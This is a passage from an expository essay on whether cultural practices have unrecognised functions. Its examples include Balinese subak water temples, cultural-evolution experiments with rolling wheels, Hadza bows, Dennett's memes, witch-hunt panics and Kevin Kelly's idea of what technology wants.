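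In the 1970s, the Indonesian government urged farmers to plant new varieties of rice as often as they could, without regard to the temple schedules. Water shortages and outbreaks of pests followed. The American anthropologist Stephen Lansing, who was studying the temples, argued that their schedules had balanced two dangers. If all the farmers along a river plant at once, they all need water at once, and those downstream may run short. If they plant at different times, insects and rats can move from one ripening field to the next. The pests starve when a large area lies fallow at the same time.

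Lansing and the economist John Miller later published a simple game that shows why farmers upstream might share their water. Let a full harvest be worth 1. If the upstream and downstream farmers plant at different times, pests destroy a fraction *p* of each group's harvest. If they plant together, the upstream farmers get a full harvest and the downstream farmers lose a fraction *w* to water shortage. The combined harvest is 2 − *w* if they plant together and 2 − 2*p* if they don't, so planting together produces more rice whenever *w* is less than 2*p*. But the downstream farmers will agree to it without compensation only if *w* is less than *p*.

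Suppose that pests would take 30 per cent and water shortage 40 per cent. The downstream farmers would get 0.6 by planting at the same time as their neighbours and 0.7 by planting at a different time, so they would plant at a different time. This would also reduce the upstream harvest from 1 to 0.7. If the upstream farmers instead gave up enough water to lower their own harvest to 0.85 and raise the downstream harvest to 0.75, both groups would do better than by planting separately. The upstream farmers therefore have a selfish reason to share water because of the pests.

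In 1993, Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer simulated 172 subaks along two Balinese rivers. They compared the results when each subak chose its own schedule, when the whole area planted together, and when subaks coordinated in groups like those that met at the temples. The temple-sized groups produced the best harvests. In another simulation, the subaks started with random schedules, and after each year every subak copied whichever neighbour had harvested most. Without anyone planning it, the subaks soon formed groups with shared schedules, much like the real ones, and harvests rose.

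In *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (2017), Lansing and colleagues again modelled farmers who choose a schedule based on their neighbours' harvests, with losses from both pests and water shortage. The model predicted that the sizes of the areas planted at the same time would follow a power law, with many small patches, a few very large ones and no typical size. The researchers found this pattern in images of real terraces. In the model, local copying also brought the total harvest close to its maximum.

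These models supply the explicit feedback loop that Elster found missing in most functional explanations. Planting together affects the harvest, farmers see the harvest, and they copy the schedule that produced it. However, a simulation shows only that such a loop could have produced the pattern, and the match with the images is indirect evidence, because many different processes produce power laws. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich criticised the earlier simulations for leaving out kings, colonial rule and the modern state, all of which affected Balinese irrigation. The simulated farmers who copied their neighbours also had no temples, so their success explains why real farmers might plant in coordinated groups, but not why those groups should meet at a temple or make offerings to a goddess. Explaining that would require showing, for instance, that the rites make people keep their agreements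 and that subaks kept the rites because of this effect.

When Lansing and Miller asked farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were worse, those upstream tended to say pests and those downstream water, as one would expect from the game. Farmers who know this and meet to agree on planting dates have a purpose in the ordinary sense, so Elster's third and fourth conditions fail for the benefit to each subak. At most, the farmers did not know that their local agreements added up to a nearly optimal pattern across a whole river system. That pattern is a selected outcome and need not have been anyone's aim.

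### A wheel that improved without a theory

Psychologists can run a small version of cultural evolution in a laboratory. The best-known experiment tested the cultural niche hypothesis, which is that complex tools emerge when people keep small improvements over many generations, often without understanding them. According to the rival cognitive niche hypothesis, complex tools emerge because people can reason about causes.

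In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi had French university students adjust a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Two things determined its speed. It was easier to spin with the weights close to the axle, but it got a better start if its centre of mass was high and towards the downhill side. The best arrangement was a compromise, because moving a weight outward to improve the start made the wheel harder to spin.

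The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel go faster, and all but the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The students earned money for their own wheels and for those of the next person. Afterwards, each looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that they would be equally fast.

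Across 14 chains, the average speed of the last wheel each student built rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres an hour, so the chains closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap between the first students' speed and the maximum. The average score on the test of understanding hardly changed, from 4.60 to 4.47 out of ten, where guessing would have produced about 3.3. The first students therefore understood a little, and the later ones built better wheels without understanding any more.

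In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a short written theory, which made no clear difference to how fast the wheels improved. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping the weights close to the axle, 17 received one about the centre of mass, six received both ideas, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who inherited only one of the two ideas did better on test questions about that idea and worse on the rest. For example, a student who had read that the weights should be balanced mostly built balanced wheels and so never saw what an unbalanced one could do. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) argue that useless theories can survive in the same way, because they influence what learners try.

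People's explanation for a custom may likewise be wrong, and it can stop them from finding the real reason. But the experiment does not show that a custom can have a purpose its followers have never thought of. The students knew the wheel was supposed to go fast, because the experimenters had told them so and paid them for speed. They often did not understand why a particular weight should be in a particular place. They also learned each wheel's speed at once, whereas a family that eats badly prepared manioc may wait years to see the effects.

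François Osiurak, Emanuelle Reynaud and colleagues doubted even the finding that understanding had not risen along the chains. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they describe a flaw in the test. "No difference" was never the right answer, but a student who assumed that the three answers came up equally often might have chosen it about a third of the time. The team built a copy of the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option. They also gave the tests to people who had never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along the chains as the wheels improved.

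Such a flaw would lower everyone's score and make an improvement harder to see, which could explain why Derex and his colleagues found none. The new result still doesn't show the direction of cause, because students who understand more may build better wheels, but inheriting better wheels may also teach them more.

In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex dealt with this problem by giving some people a task that nobody could understand. They recruited 900 participants for two experiments. Each experiment had three conditions, with 30 chains of five people per condition. Some participants adjusted a digital wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders without being told about any wheel, although the same physics determined their payments. The rest moved sliders whose settings had fixed but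 randomly assigned payments, so there was no principle to discover.

Payments rose along the chains in all three conditions. In the first experiment they rose by about 1.3 pence per generation even with random assignment, compared with 1.6 pence for the sliders that followed the physics. People whose task had a discoverable structure earned about 11 pence more on average, partly because many beginners chose symmetrical settings, which happened to work well for the wheel. The second experiment removed this advantage by using unequal weights and rewarding slow wheels instead of fast ones. Payments again rose in every condition, and people whose task had a discoverable structure still earned nearly 4 pence more, mostly during the first three generations. Watching an actual wheel gave no detectable benefit over moving abstract sliders in either experiment.

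People can improve at a task without any principle to guide them, as long as they remember what worked. Suppose that one setting in ten works well and that people try settings at random. One person with five attempts has a 41 per cent chance of finding a good setting (1 − 0.9⁵). A chain of five people with 25 attempts between them has a 93 per cent chance, provided nobody loses the setting once someone finds it. But improvements become rarer as a blind search goes on. If no two settings work equally well, the twenty-fifth attempt has only a one in 25 chance of being the best so far. A recipe or tool with dozens of parts must therefore have taken some understanding or a great deal of time to develop.

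### What bow makers know

Students working with an unfamiliar wheel may be a poor guide to people who have made the same tool all their lives, so Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Almost all Hadza men own a bow, and they may start making bows as young as three. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes interviews with 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. The researchers asked them to predict how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. For example, they asked whether an arrow would fly faster if the bow took more strength to pull, and what would happen if the string sat further from the bow.

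The bow makers understood only some of these effects. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom more than any effort to maximize performance. The researchers concluded that a complex tool can evolve among people who only partly understand it. Harris added that the two hypotheses could both be true, since some aspects of the bow did seem to depend on knowledge of causes.

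Interviews may miss what a craftsman knows but cannot put into words. A man who cannot say what a higher string would do might still notice while carving that something is wrong and correct it. Even so, the interviews show how unevenly people can understand a tool. Gaps in the Hadza's understanding do not prove that they are merely copying. The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin made this point about the wheel experiment in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, noting that the students did not tinker at random and avoided arrangements that were bad in every respect. Derex and his colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part, though Boyd still thinks the evidence on the whole favours culture.

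This research gives little support to the idea that people use tools without knowing their purpose. Every Hadza hunter knows what a bow is for. A free-floating rationale could at most explain particular features of a bow, such as its distance from the string, if hunters whose bows had that feature brought home more meat and others copied it without knowing why it helped.

### Subjective selection

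The anthropologist Manvir Singh bases a general theory of culture on the fact that people usually want something from their customs. In *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, he defines subjective selection as the retention of cultural variants that people perceive as satisfying their goals. People try things, keep what seems to work, and copy what seems to work for others. Over generations this can produce elaborate designs, but the goals and judgements of ordinary people guide the process throughout.

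People keep customs that seem to work, but they can be wrong about what works. It is easier for hunters to tell whether a new spear kills deer than whether a ritual brings rain, since rain often comes anyway. Singh (2025), in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, argues that keeping what seems to work therefore produces both good spears and impressive but useless rain magic. Rainmakers in Song dynasty China, for instance, used lizards, which look like dragons, and the Chinese had long associated dragons with rain. The method would be much less convincing to people who did not make that connection.

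Singh's main example is shamanism, in which a specialist enters an unusual state of mind to deal with spirits and offers services such as healing. One review found it in 29 of 33 hunter-gatherer societies. Some researchers have looked for a hidden benefit that would explain why it is so common, such as trances that improve thinking, but Singh finds little evidence for one. He proposes that people facing illness or bad weather want some control over it, and that shamans compete for clients by seeming unlike ordinary humans. Trances, harsh initiations and fasting help them seem different. In experiments on the Indonesian island of Siberut, Singh and Henrich found that Mentawai participants attributed more supernatural power to shamans who practiced self-denial.

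If Singh is right, the followers of shamanism already know its purpose. They go to the shaman to get well, and the practice takes the form it does because that form persuades them it will help. The shaman's fasting may still have a rationale that nobody has put into words, but the rationale would be that fasting impresses clients, not that it helps cure them. Singh's theory would also explain why people devote resources to customs at all. He complains that theories based on hidden benefits often fail to explain why people who closely track what they gain and lose would keep devoting resources to practices whose benefits they cannot see. He notes that people were slow to accept handwashing and boiled water, which worked very well but did not appear to.

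Bitter manioc is a difficult case for Singh, because the extra steps are tiring and their effect on chronic poisoning is invisible. He could reply that the steps serve other goals, such as making good bread or doing the job properly. That may be correct, but if a suitable goal can be found for every practice, his theory risks the fault that Elster found in the Marxists. To avoid circular reasoning, Singh says that each explanation must name a particular goal and say why the practice seems a good way to achieve it. Researchers could then test whether people who have the goal use the practice more than others do, and whether they give it up when something that seems better comes along. Changing how well a practice seems to work should also change how much people use it, even if its real effect stays the same.

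*Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, a commentary on Singh's work, objects that people get many of their goals from their culture, such as baking a particular kind of flat bread or pleasing a goddess of the lake. These goals are still their own, but their origin complicates the idea that culture evolves to satisfy them. A community may keep a practice because it serves a goal, and have the goal because earlier generations passed it on together with the practice.

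### How to test a claimed rationale

Anyone can invent a hidden benefit for a custom, so a claim to have found one needs checks that it could fail. The work on manioc, temples, wheels and bows suggests five:

1. **Leave the practice out.** People who skip it, or skip one step, should lose the supposed benefit. If the Zairean villagers had cut the soaking time and stayed healthy, nobody could claim that the longer soaking protected them.
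2. **Look where the benefit would be absent.** If a custom exists because it prevents some danger, it should be rarer, or fade sooner, where the danger does not arise. The researcher should say in advance which places and what span of time will count.
3. **Trace the way back from benefit to practice.** Somebody must survive, prosper, stay in the group or attract imitators because of the benefit. For Balinese planting dates, neighbours can compare harvests. For a rain dance, the researcher has to find out what happened to groups that stopped dancing.
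4. **Find out who knew, one step at a time.** Followers may know what a whole procedure is for without knowing the reason for each part. If they or the founder adopted the practice to get the benefit, the rationale is not free-floating.
5. **Separate the real effect from the apparent one.** If people abandon a practice when it stops seeming useful, although it works as well as before, then what kept it going was their own judgement of it. If it lasts among people who see no use in it, and lasts longest where it does them the most good, a hidden benefit becomes a serious explanation.

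## Who benefits when a cultural practice is well designed?

Dennett thought it was sometimes a mistake to look for a custom's hidden rationale in some benefit to the people who follow it, as most searches do. In *The Evolution of Culture*, a lecture he gave at Oxford, Dennett (1999) asked the lawyer's question *cui bono?*, Latin for "who benefits?". His example was an ant that climbs a blade of grass. Climbing does the ant no good. Its brain has been invaded by a fluke, a parasitic worm that must get into the gut of a sheep to reproduce. A sheep is more likely to swallow an ant at the top of a blade of grass, so the climbing benefits the fluke. A biologist who asked only how climbing helps ants would miss this explanation.

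Even saying that the fluke benefits is slightly inaccurate. Dennett, citing Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, noted that the fluke in the ant's brain dies without reproducing. The flukes elsewhere in the ant, which are nearly identical to it genetically, reproduce in the sheep.

Dennett argued that a benefit explains a trait only once someone shows how it leads to more copies of whatever produces the trait. Elster similarly demanded a feedback loop, but his had to pass through the people who benefit from a practice. Dennett's could pass through the people who follow the practice, their group, or the practice alone.

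"Benefit" means something different for followers, groups and practices. Followers benefit if they become healthier or happier or, by biologists' usual measure, if they leave more descendants. A group benefits if it grows, outlasts its rivals or attracts imitators. A practice has no welfare, so it benefits only in the sense that more people come to follow it.

### Benefits to followers

Historians and economists usually assume that people treat parts of their culture as goods, keeping what they like and dropping the rest. Dennett accepted that this explains a great deal. A better fishhook, for example, spreads because its users catch more fish. But he thought culture also resembles the organisms that live in and on our bodies. Biologists call these organisms mutualists if they help their hosts, commensals if they make no difference to them, and parasites if they harm them.

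People can like something that harms them. Their taste for sugar evolved because it helped their ancestors, though nobody ate sweet things to have more descendants. Today, industries and cuisines depend on this taste, and Dennett thought they had probably done more harm than good to human reproduction. A cake recipe spreads because people enjoy the cake, whether or not it is good for them.

Culture also changes what people want. Dennett imagined a woman whose sweet tooth leads her to buy a cookbook and then take a cookery course. The course is so badly run that she organises a protest, and she ends up wanting a law degree so she can reform education. The biologist E. O. Wilson had written that genes hold culture on a leash. Dennett replied that genes are more like a launching pad, from which people can get almost anywhere.

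It can be hard to say whether a practice is good for its followers. A celibate monk leaves no children, but he may have exactly the life he wants. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) discussed a related problem with Dawkins's claim that scientific ideas are unlike computer viruses because people pass them on for good reasons. Dennett agreed, but conceded that the people who judge those reasons learned their standards from their own culture. He denied that there is a neutral position from which to judge, or that people need one. Anyone who calls a practice a parasite should therefore say whether it leaves its followers with fewer children, harms their health or deprives them of something they care about.

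### Benefits to groups

A practice may burden each person who follows it and still help the group. In cultural group selection, such practices spread because groups that have them grow faster, last longer or attract more imitators than groups without them.

Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 80 people in one group and 20 in the other follow a norm of helping their neighbours. Everyone gains from living among helpful people, so each person leaves 1 + 2*p* successors, where *p* is the share of their group that follows the norm. Helping takes time and effort, so followers leave 0.5 fewer than this. Successors can be children or people who learn from someone, and in this example they behave as their parent or teacher did.

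| | Followers before | Successors per follower | Successors per non-follower | Followers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful group | 80 of 100 (80%) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 168 of 220 (76.4%) |
| Unhelpful group | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 18 of 130 (13.8%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | | | 186 of 350 (53.1%) |

The norm's share falls within both groups because followers always do worse than their neighbours. Yet its overall share rises from 50 to 53.1 per cent, because the helpful group, where most followers live, grows much faster.

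If the groups stay separate and nothing else changes, the overall share of people who help peaks at about 58 per cent after three generations and then falls, because the helpful group slowly fills with people who do not help. For the norm to survive, something has to keep the groups different. Newcomers might conform to the majority, for example, or people might punish those who break the norm. In the example, following the norm would be the better choice if punishment reduced each offender's number of successors by more than 0.5 and punishing did not reduce the followers' own number.

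However, Dennett cited work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading theorists of cultural evolution, showing that a group can use punishment to maintain nearly any behaviour that its norms support strongly enough. A norm's persistence is therefore poor evidence that it helps the group. Showing that it helps requires comparing groups and finding that those with the norm fared better because of it.

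*Perspectives on Cultural Evolution* (Dennett, 2014) describes a workshop at which Boyd explained that he and his colleagues had taken the idea from fairly uncontroversial work in population genetics. The participants, who came from rival schools, accepted the explanation but still disagreed about how important the process is.

### A practice that spreads at its followers' expense

Sober and Wilson admitted that their model could not explain why a particular useless practice had evolved in a particular culture. Dennett thought memes could explain it. He imagined an early human who drums on a log for no reason and finds the sound slightly better than silence. Others feel an urge to join in, and soon everyone drums, even if the noise scares away the game. He called this a just-so story, and it shows only that a useless practice could spread this way.

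A harmful practice can spread if it wins converts fast enough. Suppose that every 100 followers raise only 80 children who keep the practice, but persuade 30 outsiders to adopt it. The next generation will have 110 followers. If the practice passed only from parent to child, it would shrink by a fifth each generation. *Breaking the Spell* (2006), American Scientist's review of Dennett's book on religion, similarly argues that harmful ideas have a better chance in large societies, where people learn from many strangers. In small societies, people learn mostly from relatives and from neighbours who depend on one another, so an idea that ruins its carriers tends to disappear with them.

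Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. In *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) argue that the persecutions spread although they did nobody much good. People had long feared harmful magic, but more elaborate beliefs appeared in the western Alps in the fifteenth century. Witches supposedly made a pact with the Devil, flew at night and met at gatherings called sabbats. Because all this was supposed to happen in secret, courts treated witchcraft as an exceptional crime and relaxed the usual limits on torture.

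Together, these beliefs could make one accusation lead to many more. Torture made suspects confess, and interrogators, who assumed that anyone who had been to a sabbat had seen other witches there, demanded names. Since witches were believed to fly, the people named might live far away, and the hunt could then spread to another town.

The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought the system of witch-hunting was "too well designed" to be what it seemed, and concluded that the rich had used it to turn the anger of the poor against imaginary enemies. Other scholars thought the persecutions served the church, men, greedy officials or village unity. Specialists have largely abandoned these theories as general explanations. In the surviving documents, persecutors express fear of witches and discuss none of these aims. Women often made accusations, and about a quarter of the victims were men. Trials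 were expensive, and the persecutors seldom got the property of the people they executed. Large hunts also left communities more divided.

Hofhuis and Boudry's main example is the region around the German city of Trier, where a severe witch panic broke out around 1590 after years of bad weather. A boy said he had visited a sabbat and described the people he had seen there. In earlier trials, interrogators had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names from each suspect, but one suspect at Trier gave 60. The courts burned hundreds of people, including the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself. The hunt damaged Trier's reputation, and a few decades later people wrote about it with anguish in the city's records.

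News of the hunt spread through pamphlets, sermons and a well-known manual by a local bishop. Other towns adopted the belief in huge sabbats, the reliance on child witnesses and the low standard of proof, and some of them held hunts on a similar scale. In Holland, people who believed in sabbats at all imagined something like a small dance nearby, and trials seldom led to more than a few executions. Hofhuis and Boudry argue that small trials attracted little attention, so the beliefs behind them did not spread far. Over many rounds, the versions that happened to cause the largest hunts became the best known and the most widely imitated.

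Some people did promote witch-hunting deliberately. In 1487 the friar Heinrich Kramer published the *Hammer of Witches* to persuade others to hunt witches. But he barely mentioned the sabbat, which later did much to enlarge the hunts, and a long lull followed his book. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that he did not realise how useful the sabbat would be. They also doubt that cultural group selection can explain the hunts, because large ones harmed communities, seldom recurred in the same place, and came and went too quickly for groups to compete.

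In Nautilus' *Why Did Witch Hunts Go Viral?*, Margaret Farrell, a doctoral student in the philosophy of science, objects that calling a belief "selfish" only restates that it reinforces itself. She suggests that conformity may have mattered more. In an experiment by Solomon Asch, about a third of the subjects agreed with an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after seven actors had given it. If people in a frightened town behaved similarly, only a few needed to believe the accusations. She adds that researchers can model how a belief spreads with the mathematics of epidemics, without mentioning memes, though she admits that neither approach explains why these particular beliefs spread.

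Farrell is right about the word "selfish", but her objection does not address Hofhuis and Boudry's claim that selection explains how the belief came to include large sabbats. Self-reinforcement explains only why a hunt grows once it has begun. The claim about selection is historical and could be false. Their evidence is a handful of well-documented hunts. Large hunts might also have produced the stories of large sabbats, since torturing more suspects produces more names. To find out, historians would need a broad sample of trials, including small ones, with a record of what people in each place believed beforehand.

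The hunts may also have served some people's goals as they spread. Officials wanted to find witches, and Trier's methods seemed to find them. Singh's subjective selection, in which people keep practices that seem to satisfy their goals, could therefore explain why other towns copied those methods. Torture produced confessions whether or not there were any witches, so the methods would have looked successful anywhere.

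Hofhuis and Boudry could accept this, because they think the persecutors were sincere. Their related paper, *Parasites of the Mind*, takes up Millikan's challenge to show how a piece of culture could acquire a purpose that conflicts with people's own purposes. It rejects the view that all culture consists of selfish agents, and it reserves the term "parasite" for certain systems of false belief rather than applying it to every practice that reduces reproduction. If Hofhuis and Boudry are right, the belief in large sabbats had a free-floating rationale, because it had the function of widening the hunts, which nobody had in mind and which defeated the persecutors' aim of protecting their communities.

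Large witch hunts became less common after the 1630s. Hofhuis and Boudry compare this decline to a population becoming immune to a disease, but the comparison leaves out how people brought the decline about. Critics saw what the trials had done and argued against the way courts conducted them, and people could understand those arguments and act on them.

### Do people copy ideas or rebuild them?

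The French anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a more general problem for memes in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). He argued that two ideas can be very similar, and one can even have caused the other, although nobody copied anything. For B to be a true copy of A, he required that:

1. A helps to cause B.
2. B resembles A in the relevant respects.
3. The process that produces B gets the information that makes them alike from A.

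Contagious laughter meets the first two conditions but not the third. One person's laugh may set off another's, and the two may sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh.

Sperber imagined people reproducing a drawing from memory. They would do badly with a random scribble but well with a five-pointed star, because they would recognise the star and draw one the way they already knew. The star could pass through a long chain of people almost unchanged even though nobody had copied its lines. Sperber called this kind of process attraction, in which people with similar minds and surroundings keep changing an idea in the same direction. The anthropologist Scott Atran similarly argued in *The Trouble with Memes* that people rarely pass on culture faithfully and constantly alter what they hear.

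Selection cannot preserve an advantage that is lost in transmission. Suppose one version of a story gains 5 per cent more tellers in each round than are needed to keep its numbers steady, but 10 per cent of those tellers change it into something else. Its numbers are multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 in each round, so it dies out despite its advantage. But if tellers also keep turning other stories into this one, it can become common without any advantage. Its popularity would then be better evidence of how people think than of any effect that helped the story spread.

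Stories of the sabbat could have become similar through copying or reconstruction. Interrogators asked suspects questions from manuals, which is a fairly direct kind of copying. But people in different towns also shared many fears, such as fears of night-time gatherings and hidden enemies, and may have rebuilt similar stories from a few hints.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore, one of the main defenders of memes, replies to such doubts by returning to Dawkins's definition. In her view, a meme is whatever people imitate, whether the copying is very faithful, as with printed text, or rough, as with a gesture. She does not expect memes to work just like genes, which have had billions of years to evolve accurate copying. This definition makes it hard to deny that memes exist, but it doesn't settle how much of culture spreads by imitation or how often selection shapes it.

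Dennett gave a more useful answer after the 2014 workshop, which Sperber attended. He suggested that a close look may show that people aren't copying an idea at all, while from further away the results may look just as if they were. Attraction can even help selection by reducing endless small variations to a few stable types. For example, no two people pronounce a word identically, but listeners ignore most of the differences and then say the word in their own way, so the word survives. Sperber agreed that the less detailed view may be better for some questions. The anthropologist Francisco Gil-White, who is critical of memes, goes further. He argues in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)* that selection can build up adaptations without exact replication, so the whole dispute over copying is a distraction.

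Sperber's colleague Nicolas Claidière asked whether experiments could separate attraction from selection. One possible experiment would give each person in a chain a single example to reproduce, so that nobody could choose among examples. If separate chains still arrived at the same form, attraction would explain it, but if they did so only when people had several examples to choose from, selection would be the better explanation.

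### From folk religion to stewards

In his book *Breaking the Spell* (2006), Dennett applied these ideas to religion. He offered a family of "proto-theories" and conceded that they might be wrong. Marsh (2006), in a review also titled *Breaking the Spell*, divides them into two groups. Religion might appeal to the mind as sugar does to the tongue, or it might live among people as a symbiont, which could help them, harm them or do neither.

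Dennett thought the earliest religions had no designers. The American Scientist review describes two ideas he borrowed from anthropologists. Atran argued that people readily see minds in things like storms, and Pascal Boyer argued that supernatural stories spread best when they are strange enough to remember but ordinary enough to understand. The reviewer accepts the first idea as a partial explanation but doubts the second, because a memorable story need not be credible. The *Iliad*, for example, has lasted for thousands of years, but nobody organises their life around it. Dennett also considered benefits to believers, such as the comfort and better health that might come from thinking a god cares about them.

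The next stage was a kind of domestication. Darwin observed that people first changed dog breeds without meaning to, by breeding from their best animals, and that some breeders only later aimed at a particular result. Dennett thought religion developed in much the same way. Greene summarises the account in *Breaking the Spell*, a hostile review. Shamans became stewards of folk religion, and carefully crafted reasons for its beliefs and practices replaced the earlier free-floating rationales. Priests later took over as religions became organised, and they used secrecy, deception and doctrines that protected the faith from being disproved.

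Suppose that people who chant together make fewer mistakes, because anyone who forgets a line can follow the others. Group chants would then survive longer than solo ones, even if everyone joined in only for the company. A priest who notices this might require the whole congregation to chant so that nobody forgets the words. The practice would be the same, but its rationale would no longer be free-floating.

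Stewards cannot simply decide what will last. Dennett's lecture describes how the composer Leonard Bernstein and a friend, annoyed by the low standard of popular songs, set out to write a hit and failed. Priests who revise a ritual also have to wait to see whether people keep it. The American Scientist reviewer notes that modern religions nevertheless depend on deliberate investment in holy books, seminaries and catechisms, so undesigned selection probably does not explain most of what they now contain.

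In *Darwin's Cathedral* (2002), David Sloan Wilson gives the group a much larger role in his account of religion. He and others argued that religious belief is an adaptation for cooperation. If people believe that a powerful god sees everything they do, they may keep their promises even when no neighbour is watching, and the community then needs much less policing. In the example of the two groups, this would be like getting people to follow the helpful norm without anyone having to punish those who break it.

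Dennett did not rule this out, but the reviewer reports that he was more drawn to benefits for the individual believer and did not think religion was a single thing with a single evolutionary cause. He also left open whether religious memes do harm, which Dawkins tended to assume. Dennett's approach fits the variety of religions better, but Wilson's makes a clearer prediction. If belief in a watchful god spread because it helped groups, then groups that held it should have cooperated more and outlasted or absorbed similar groups that did not. Dennett allowed so many beneficiaries that some version of his account could fit almost any result.

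The stewards of a practice have interests of their own, which makes it even harder to identify who benefits. A rule against questioning the priest might comfort believers, unite the congregation, help the faith spread or keep the priest in his job. Each possibility requires different evidence. Even if the priest introduced the rule to keep his job, congregations may have kept it after his death for some other reason.

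## Does technology want anything?

The belief in witches' sabbats could spread at people's expense without wanting to spread, and Hofhuis and Boudry never suggested that it wanted to. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, does say that technology wants things. His book *What Technology Wants* (2010) is about the technium, his word for the interconnected system of technology and the culture that sustains it. The technium includes hammers, power grids and computer chips, as well as laws and works of art.

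Kelly does not mean that this system is conscious. In an essay of the same name on his blog, The Technium, he described its wants as "not deliberations, but rather tendencies". In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, he compared them to a plant leaning towards the light.

The most basic of these wants is self-perpetuation. *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* (Cooperman, 2023) quotes Kelly's claim that the technium wants "to perpetuate itself, to keep itself going", as living systems do. Kelly also lists greater diversity, complexity and specialisation. As an example of specialisation, the first hammer was a general tool, and people later made separate hammers for breaking bone and pounding wood.

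Kelly traces these tendencies to the way technologies depend on one another. People need a saw to make a hammer, a hammer to make a saw, and, in a modern factory, computers to make both. In a 2023 interview, Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, he called the result "a persistent system with agency" whose leanings are independent of human ones. This is a much stronger claim than saying that tools tend to become specialised, a trend that human wants could fully explain. A carpenter, for example, buys a second hammer because she wants to do two jobs well.

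Kelly sometimes credits technology with purposes that belong to people. He estimated in the talk that about three-quarters of the energy Americans use goes to servicing technology, since most of a car's petrol moves the car and not the driver. But the car moves only because the driver wants to go somewhere.

### Inventions made more than once

Kelly's main evidence that the technium has its own direction is that people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. He says that 23 inventors made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, though Gray's was only a notice of an invention he was still working on. Kelly argues that Gray would have got the patent if Bell had never filed.

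The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had made a similar argument in 1922. Their paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas thought that a discovery requires able people and the right existing knowledge. Any large population contains able people, so the state of knowledge largely determines what they discover and when.

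Robert Merton, who proposed the hidden function for Hopi rain ceremonies, took this further in 1961 by arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, including 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three. He thought many discoveries look like one person's work only because rivals gave up when they read that somebody else had succeeded. Scientists' rush to publish suggests that they expect competition, but the argument is hard to refute because a rival who gave up never made the discovery. Merton still left room for genius. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, so he did alone what would otherwise have taken many people.

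Multiple invention can happen without anything aiming at it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new material makes some device possible, and that each of 1,000 engineers, working separately, has a one in 500 chance of building it that year. The chance that nobody does is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. The chance that exactly one does is about 27 per cent. That leaves 59 per cent for two or more, so multiple invention is the most likely result even though no system guides the engineers.

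The calculation also leaves out why the engineers try. If gaslight is dirty and customers will pay for something better, two dozen people may well try to make an electric lamp, using whatever parts have recently become available. By contrast, Kelly's thesis, as the novelist Cory Doctorow summarised it in Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's WHAT TECHNOLOGY WANTS* (2010), is that technology creates itself and uses humans to do its bidding. The number of inventors also depends on how the invention is described. Many people made a wire glow in a glass bulb, but far fewer made a lamp that was cheap and durable enough to sell.

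Bell and Gray could read the same journals, so prehistory might be a better test. Kelly says that about 60 early technologies, such as pottery, weaving and the domestication of dogs, appeared in a similar order on five continents that had little contact with one another. Dogs are a poor example, because people brought them to the Americas from Asia. Some of the order is also unavoidable, since glazing pots requires pottery. The sequences did not always match, either. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but archaeologists have found no carts there from before the Spanish conquest. The region had no large animals to pull carts, which may be why people there made so little use of the wheel.

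Salon's review of *What Technology Wants* similarly objects that an invention can seem inevitable once it exists, because people can look back and find sufficient conditions for whatever happened. Ogburn and Thomas's list has the same weakness, because it omits inventions that people could have made but did not.

Kelly supports his case with biology, saying that eyes evolved independently about 30 times, venomous stings about 20 times and flapping wings four times. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who reviewed the book for The New York Times, has argued elsewhere that such convergence cannot show that evolution was bound to produce a given trait, because some complex traits, including human intelligence, evolved only once. Kelly says that minds also evolved "many, many times", which is true if the term includes minds like an octopus's. Many animals live in the light and benefit from seeing, so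 selection can favour eyes separately in each lineage, and even the repeated evolution of eyes does not show that evolution aims at anything.

### What it takes to have a goal

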